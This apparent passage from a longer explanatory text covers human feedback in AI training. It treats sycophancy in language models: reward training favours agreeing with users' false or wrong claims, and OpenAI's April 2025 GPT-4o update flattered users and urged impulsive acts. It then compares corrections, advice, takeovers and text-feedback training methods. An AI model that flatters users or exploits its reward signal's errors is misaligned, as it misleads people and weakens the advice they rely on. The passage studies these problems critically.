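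Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 1 point would return the model to agreeing 20 per cent of the time. They prove that the right penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while keeping it from becoming more sycophantic than it was at the start. But they didn't train a model this way, and the method needs a program that reliably detects such agreement. Training would tend to exploit that program's errors too.

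### Is agreement always flattery?

Most early measurements didn't check whether the user was right, so they could count justified agreement as a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to assess both the user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it in three sets of human comparisons. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

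| Comparisons | All claims | Correct factual claims | Wrong claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.6 | 14.5 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 8.6 | 14.2 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 1.5 | 4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three sets, so people's preference for agreement is weaker than is usually claimed, and much of it concerns cases where agreement is right. It can still do harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a reward model trained mostly on correct claims may learn that agreement is good in general and then reward agreement with wrong claims. They examined only the comparisons and trained no models on them, so they could not say how often this happens.

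The figure of 23.4 for Chatbot Arena is the most troubling, because many people now ask chatbots for advice about their relationships. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but eleven leading models sided with them 51 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with either a flattering or a more candid chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

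In a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering answers about 9 per cent higher in quality than non-flattering ones, trusted the model that gave them more and were more willing to use it again. A reward model that correctly predicted such ratings would favour flattery. Collecting more ratings of the same kind, or fitting several reward models to them, would only reproduce that preference more accurately.

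### Better-informed judges

For questions of fact, the natural remedy is to use judges who know the answer. Sharma and colleagues tested ordinary judges on 266 common misconceptions. Five crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that explained the mistake and a persuasive one that confirmed it. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

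Asking more people helps only if most of them are likely to be right. If each worker has a 70 per cent chance of choosing the right answer, a majority vote of five is right 84 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right only 32 per cent of the time, so voting increases errors on the questions that workers usually get wrong.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much a perfect judge would help. They told a model to flatter, had it write 4,096 answers about each misconception, and selected the best. About 75 per cent of the hardest misconceptions went uncorrected when the reward model for Claude 2 made the selection, compared with about 25 per cent when the judge always preferred the truth. Presumably the model had written no truthful answers about that remaining 25 per cent. A knowledgeable judge can therefore remove most of this kind of flattery, but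 the perfect judge was a computer simulation. Real experts would achieve less, and they could not look up whether a stranger was right in a quarrel.

Developers can also replace people's raw preferences with written criteria that an AI judge applies, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues show how this can bring flattery back. They asked a language model to write marking criteria for 20 desirable qualities. Its criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. A small model trained on criteria that stressed these qualities gave in to users inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, against 36.9 per cent with criteria that stressed the opposite. The difference is small, but it grew steadily during training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 updates to 3.0 after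 1,000. The researchers had picked the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and with randomly chosen qualities the effect went in both directions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

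A small change in weights could have been enough to favour flattery. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.14. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.02. OpenAI didn't publish the actual weights.

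The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those required for a release measured flattery. It also did well in a trial with a small number of users. The trial recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These largely measure the same approval that the new signal had rewarded, so the trial was unlikely to reveal a model that had become too good at winning approval. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

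By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and this removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

If OpenAI's explanation is right, human feedback strongly influenced the model, but in a direction nobody had chosen. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, discourages flattery. Users who pressed a button were each judging one answer, not voting for a more flattering chatbot. OpenAI fixed the problem without using the reward, by adding a written instruction and restoring a copy of the old model, both of which worked within days. The episode is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because several things changed at once and OpenAI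 called its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases and to let testers' concerns block a release even when the metrics look good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The tests seem more promising, because long-term satisfaction is also a form of approval, and participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more inclined to return to the chatbot that flattered them.

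### Whose preferences

Even well-informed people want different things, so the choice of raters can decide what the model does. Suppose that 80 per cent of one group like a chatbot to reassure them, but only 30 per cent of another group do. If 70 per cent of the raters come from the first group, reassurance wins 65 per cent of comparisons; if only 30 per cent do, it wins 45 per cent. With a low KL penalty coefficient of 0.1 and a starting model that reassures people half the time, the ideal policy reassures them 99.8 per cent of the time in the first case and 12 per cent in the second. People's opinions are the same in both cases and the reward model fits the votes perfectly, so the difference comes only from which raters were recruited.

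The three sets of comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied show differences of this kind. The raters were crowdworkers playing the part of a user, volunteers on a public website, and people recruited in five countries for a project on diverse values. When answers responded to wrong claims about morals or relationships, the volunteers favoured the more agreeable answer by a wide margin, while the international group slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The questions, answers and instructions also differed, so the choice of raters may not explain the whole difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative raters, but didn't test whether a model trained on such raters' judgements would flatter less.

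Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings represent a chatbot's many users unevenly, because they come only from those who choose to give them. Cobot had the same problem on a smaller scale. Some of the people affected by a chatbot's answers can't rate them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view, but the user rating the answer may still be satisfied with it.

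OpenAI concedes that "a single default can't capture every preference" among the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025. It planned to offer several default personalities and to look for democratic ways of collecting feedback on the defaults. Adapting the model to each user would avoid averaging everyone's wishes, but it can make flattery worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before questions designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had almost no effect, so the models seem to have been responding to information about the user.

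## Feedback given as corrections or words instead of a number

When a user gives a flattering answer a thumbs-down, the developer learns that the user disliked it but not what the user wanted instead. The agent then has to find a better answer by trial and error. A person who corrects the answer, or explains what is wrong with it, supplies some of the missing information. This should give people more control over learning, because it leaves less for the agent to discover, but it usually takes more knowledge and effort.

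### From scores to demonstrations

Najar and Chetouani rank ways of training an agent by how much they limit its exploration. Autonomous learning, in which the agent has only a programmed reward function, gives people the least control. Scores come next, followed by corrections, guidance (a shortlist of actions to try next), instructions (which name one action) and finally demonstrations.

The table extends the earlier example of an agent that tries ten actions in random order until it finds the right one. It shows the average number of mistakes with each kind of feedback.

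| Feedback | What the person supplies | Average mistakes | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing during learning | 4.5, or more if the reward comes late | A reward function written beforehand |
| Score | "Right" or "wrong" after each action | 4.5 | The ability to judge an action |
| Correction | The right action after a wrong one | 0.9 | Knowledge of the right action |
| Guidance | A shortlist of three actions | 1 | A rough idea of what to do next |
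| Instruction | The right action beforehand | 0 | Knowledge of the right action, in time |
| Demonstration | The whole task | 0 | The ability to perform the task |

Najar and Chetouani base their ranking on arguments about the information in each kind of feedback, not on an experiment. Scores are near the bottom because "wrong" rules out only one action, while a correction rules out nine. The order of corrections and guidance is less certain. Guidance that gives the robot a shortlist of two actions would lead to half a mistake on average, and a shortlist of five would lead to two mistakes. Guidance also affects what the robot learns only indirectly.

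Demonstrations give a further kind of control. A robot may fail to follow an instruction, but if a person moves its arm or steers it with a joystick, it performs exactly the actions the person chose. But the person has to be able to do the task and concentrate throughout. Someone with limited mobility may find it much easier to give a spoken instruction. In a fast task, demonstrating can be easier, because the right moment may pass before the person has finished speaking.

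People can reduce the effort by writing general rules in advance, such as "if the path is blocked, turn left". They then decide exactly when each rule applies and don't have to watch the robot, but they have to foresee the situations that matter and know what the robot can sense and do. Saying "turn left" at the right moment is easier, but the robot has to work out whether the instruction also applies at the next junction. A person can therefore control one action completely but have much less control over the habit the robot learns from it.

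### When people can only give scores

An early study using Sophie's Kitchen, the cake-baking simulation, shows how much people want to do more than give scores. Thomaz and Breazeal, with Guy Hoffman, asked 18 people to train the robot, Sophie, with a slider that sent rewards between −1 and 1. People could click on an object to attach a reward to it, but the learning algorithm ignored which object they had chosen. The instructions described the rewards as feedback and stated that participants couldn't tell Sophie what to do.

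Many participants tried to use rewards as suggestions anyway. For eight of them, fewer than half of the rewards they attached to objects were for the object Sophie had last used. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray on a shelf while Sophie was facing it. Leaving either one there was not a step in baking the cake, so the reward only made sense as a suggestion to pick it up. Many later stopped attaching rewards to objects, and several said in interviews that it didn't seem to work.

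About 70 per cent of the rewards were positive, and most participants favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some believed that the robot would learn better from encouragement. Unlike Cobot's users, participants gave more feedback as training went on, apparently because they could see that it was helping. All but one taught Sophie the task, so scores were enough to train the robot. But scores did not convey well what people were trying to communicate, which helps explain why Sophie learned better once people could also guide it.

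### Judging actions or suggesting them

To compare judgement with instruction directly, Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, had the same 24 people train two agents to play a rescue game. Each agent had to find an injured person and take them to an exit while avoiding a radiation leak. Participants trained one agent with spoken judgements such as "that's great", which it used through policy shaping, and the other with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right".

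The second agent obeyed each word immediately and kept following it for a set number of steps. It also remembered the advice it had followed in each position, replacing older advice with newer advice. In positions without advice, it used ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward function written by the researchers.

When people gave advice instead of judgements, they spent less time training, and the agent earned more reward and finished the game in fewer steps. The number of spoken inputs did not differ significantly, so each piece of advice seems to have achieved more than each judgement. Participants also found the advised agent less frustrating and better at doing the task as they intended.

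In Krening and Feigh's simulations, two pieces of advice, "down" and then "right", were enough to send the agent along the shortest path, which passed close to the radiation. It finished in 10 steps with a reward of 102 on every attempt. Four pieces of advice sent it on a safer route that took 12 steps and earned 100. The agent kept to this route as advised, whereas an ordinary reward maximiser would eventually have gone back to the shorter path because it earned slightly more reward.

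It would have followed bad advice just as closely. In another simulation, a program gave advice at random moments 20 per cent of the time. When the agent followed each piece of advice for five steps, its results were better at first but worse later, because it remembered some advice for places where following it meant walking into a wall. Krening and Feigh expect a person would soon correct this, but the person would have to keep watching.

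The study with people is good evidence that advice worked better in this system, but it doesn't isolate the value of advice itself. The advised agent applied each word to several positions. The two agents also processed speech differently. One detected four known words, while the other used software trained on film reviews to decide whether a remark was positive, and that software may have missed some judgements. Because the judgements entered through policy shaping, the study didn't compare advice with feedback used as reward.

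*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) comes closer to that comparison. In it, 20 people either judged an agent's actions, with the judgements used as rewards, or recommended actions. The recommendations were about twice as accurate as the judgements, and the people who gave recommendations were willing to help for longer. The groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result counts against the idea that judging is always easier. In a simple task, someone who knows the right move can name it, while judging the agent's last move requires keeping track of what it did and when.

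The advantage should shrink or disappear when people don't know the right move. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that this kind of advice assumes the user knows at least one nearly optimal way to do the task. When people can only recognise success, as with Hopper's backflip, they have to rely on scores and comparisons.

### Taking over from a robot

In robot learning, people often combine demonstrations with corrections. A robot trained only on demonstrations has seen little except good performance. If it has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without one. After a mistake it may be in a position that no demonstration covered, which makes another mistake more likely. Someone who takes over at that point shows the robot how to recover from the mistakes it actually makes.

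Teaching robots through corrections is an old idea. Najar and Chetouani describe a system from 2009 in which the teacher could correct any wrong action while the robot reproduced a demonstrated task. Another, from 2011, let a teacher select part of a recorded run and apply a ready-made adjustment to that whole part. Newer systems differ mainly in how they combine corrections with reward.

In HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024, a robot arm practises tasks such as inserting a memory module into a computer's circuit board. A person watches and can take over at any time with a device that moves the arm. The reward comes from a classifier that recognises success in camera images. The system stores the person's actions with its demonstrations and uses them heavily in training. It uses the reward to estimate how valuable those actions were, as it does with the robot's own, rather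 than simply copying them.

This lets the robot improve on its teacher. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, the robots succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. By taking over, people controlled where the robot explored, but the reward determined what it finally learned. If the classifier mistook a loosely inserted module for a finished job, the robot might learn to leave modules loose despite careful human corrections.

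The company Physical Intelligence gave takeovers more authority in π*0.6, a robot model it released in 2025. People label each practice run as a success or a failure, and a value function learned from these labels estimates whether each of the robot's actions was better than expected. The training program uses these estimates to mark actions as good or bad, except that it marks everything a person does during a takeover as good. The model learns to produce both kinds of action, and when the robot is in use, its software requests good ones.

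This method trains the robot to copy corrections and uses rewards to sort the robot's own actions. Physical Intelligence reported that the full method more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. Since training used corrections and rewards together, those results don't show how much each contributed. Copying every correction also assumes that the person always corrects well, so the robot is trained to copy clumsy takeovers too.

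### Training on answers revised after a comment

A person can correct a language model's answer by rewriting it, but that takes nearly as much skill as writing one from scratch. A comment is often quicker. Current models can usually use a comment to improve an answer straight away, but the improvement is lost when the conversation ends. Several methods from 2026 are meant to make the model give the improved answer the first time, without the comment.

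*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods. In the first, self-distillation, the model in effect learns from a version of itself that has read a judge's comment. The model answers a question, the judge comments on the answer, and the model writes a revised answer with the comment in view. The training program then changes the probability that the model gives the revised answer when it sees only the question.

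This method still uses a reward, because some revisions are wrong. The size and direction of each update depend on

A = reward of the revised answer − average reward of the first answers

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, so the average reward is 0.25. After the comments, all eight revisions are right. GRPO normally compares the revisions with one another, so each would get an advantage of zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Song and colleagues compare them with the first answers instead, so each revision gets an advantage of 0.75. A wrong revision would get −0.25 and become less likely. This matters most when the comments work well, because if 95 per cent of revisions are right, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no wrong one.

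In the second method, comment prediction, the model also learns to predict the judge's comments on its answers. The comment on a wrong answer gives the model many words to learn from, even when no attempt at the question has earned a reward. A model trained this way can later comment on its own work and revise it, although the benefit levels off after a few rounds.

Song and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The table compares the model's first answers, given without comments, after different kinds of training. The first four rows show the percentage of correct answers, and the last shows a mark out of 10 for stories. Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth.

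| Task | Before training | GRPO, reward only | GRPO with comments and revisions | Self-distillation | Comment prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (grid puzzle) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench (story writing) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

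The gains were very large on puzzles and modest in mathematics. Showing the model comments during ordinary GRPO training mostly taught it to revise, and its first answers were usually no better than with rewards alone. One exception was Binary Matrix, where comments raised accuracy from 12.5 to 95.0 per cent without either of the new methods.

A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, not people, wrote these comments. The learner therefore had help from a model nearly 30 times its size, while the model trained on rewards alone had none, so part of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge. When Song and colleagues replaced each comment with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation worked less well. This supports using comments rather than a bare verdict, but the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with shorter, vaguer or mistaken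 comments from ordinary users.

### Finding the mistake inside an answer

A revised answer may differ from the first in hundreds of places, only a few of which matter. In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the model doesn't write a second answer. Their method, SDPO, has the model reconsider each token of the original answer after reading the feedback. The advantage of a token is

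A = ln(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

One of their examples is a request for a short Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes "range(1, n + 1)", which includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the model gave the plus sign after "n" a probability of 0.8 and a closing bracket 0.15. When the model can see the feedback, these probabilities become 0.1 and 0.85, so the plus sign gets an advantage of −2.08 and the bracket gets 1.73. The other tokens in the function have advantages near zero because the feedback hardly changes their probabilities. Ordinary GRPO would have given every token in the answer the same advantage.

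The model acts as both student and teacher, which can make training unstable. When Hübotter and colleagues let the teacher change freely with the student, training eventually broke down. Making the teacher change more slowly prevented this.

The researchers tested SDPO on 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus a correct solution if the model had found one in another attempt. SDPO solved 48.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 41.2 per cent for an improved version of GRPO, and reached GRPO's final score after generating a quarter as many answers.

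Written feedback accounts for only part of this gain. After 60 updates, accuracy was 39.9 per cent with only error messages and test results, 42.6 with only the model's own correct solutions, and 48.3 with both. Written feedback alone therefore did no better than GRPO's final result with a numerical reward, though GRPO had trained for 20 more updates. The method also raised average accuracy on science questions and tool use from 66.6 to 70.2 per cent when it had only successful attempts to learn from and no written comments. It still needed a program to check which attempts succeeded, even though the update didn't use the result as a reward.

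More precise credit explains another part of the gain. When Hübotter and colleagues gave every token in an answer the same advantage, the average over that answer, SDPO still beat GRPO but by less. Models trained with SDPO also wrote answers that were, on average, less than a third as long as those from GRPO. In one chemistry example, the GRPO model kept repeating its reasoning for 5,549 tokens and chose the wrong option, while the SDPO model chose the right one in 764.

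The method depends on how well the model can use feedback. Its lead over GRPO was small for the smaller Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO with an older model of 1.5 billion parameters. This limits the control a comment gives, because even a perfect explanation of a mistake changes only the behavior the model can connect to it.

Comments are most useful when the model has never succeeded. When every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from GRPO because the rewards are all the same, but the error messages still differ. Hübotter and colleagues applied SDPO to single, very hard programming problems, updating the model after each failed attempt. SDPO took a third as many attempts as repeated sampling or an ordinary conversation with feedback to reach the same chance of finding a solution.

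### From programs' messages to people's comments

Learning without any reward is harder. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to handle customer-service conversations and to write code that operates several apps. Their method, SELF, uses only the messages that tools and programs return after each action. It combines SDPO's approach with learning to predict those messages, much as Song and colleagues' second method predicts comments.

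With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, SELF's success rate was 4.1 percentage points higher than GRPO's in customer service and 3.6 points higher in the app tasks, even though GRPO had a reward to learn from. SELF beat SDPO by more, 6.4 and 10.7 points, so GRPO must have beaten SDPO by about 2 and 7 points, the reverse of the result on programming problems. A message such as "address updated" reports what an action did but not whether it was right, so adding it to the teacher's input may not help much. Written feedback is not always better than a number, because some messages contain little information about what the agent should have done.

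People's comments often contain that information, but collecting them for these methods would take a lot of human work, because each comment concerns one answer and training keeps producing new answers. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had people write comments on summaries. A model used the comments to revise the summaries, then learned by imitating the best revisions. Song and colleagues tested a similar form of imitation that kept only the correct revisions, and it did worse than their own method, which also learns from the wrong ones. Predicting comments might reduce the human work, as reward models do for scores, but Song and colleagues kept their judge commenting throughout training.

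Users write a lot of feedback without being asked, such as "No, I meant the flight on Friday." Guo and colleagues cite work by Kleine Buening and colleagues, also from 2026, that uses these follow-up messages for self-distillation. This takes no extra effort from users and uses what they said instead of reducing it to a thumbs-down.

Training on corrections also raises the problem of how widely to apply one person's correction. "Don't include n" may be one user's preference, since the original request for numbers "from 1 to n" would normally include n. If the model learns to leave n out without being told, its answers will be wrong for everyone else. Mistaken objections could do similar harm. A model that gives in as quickly as Claude 1.3 would assign its original answer a lower probability after reading such an objection, and self-distillation would then train it to give the wrong answer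 before anyone had objected. A developer can guard against this by checking the revised answers with a reward, as Song and colleagues do, but the result then depends once again on how good the reward is.
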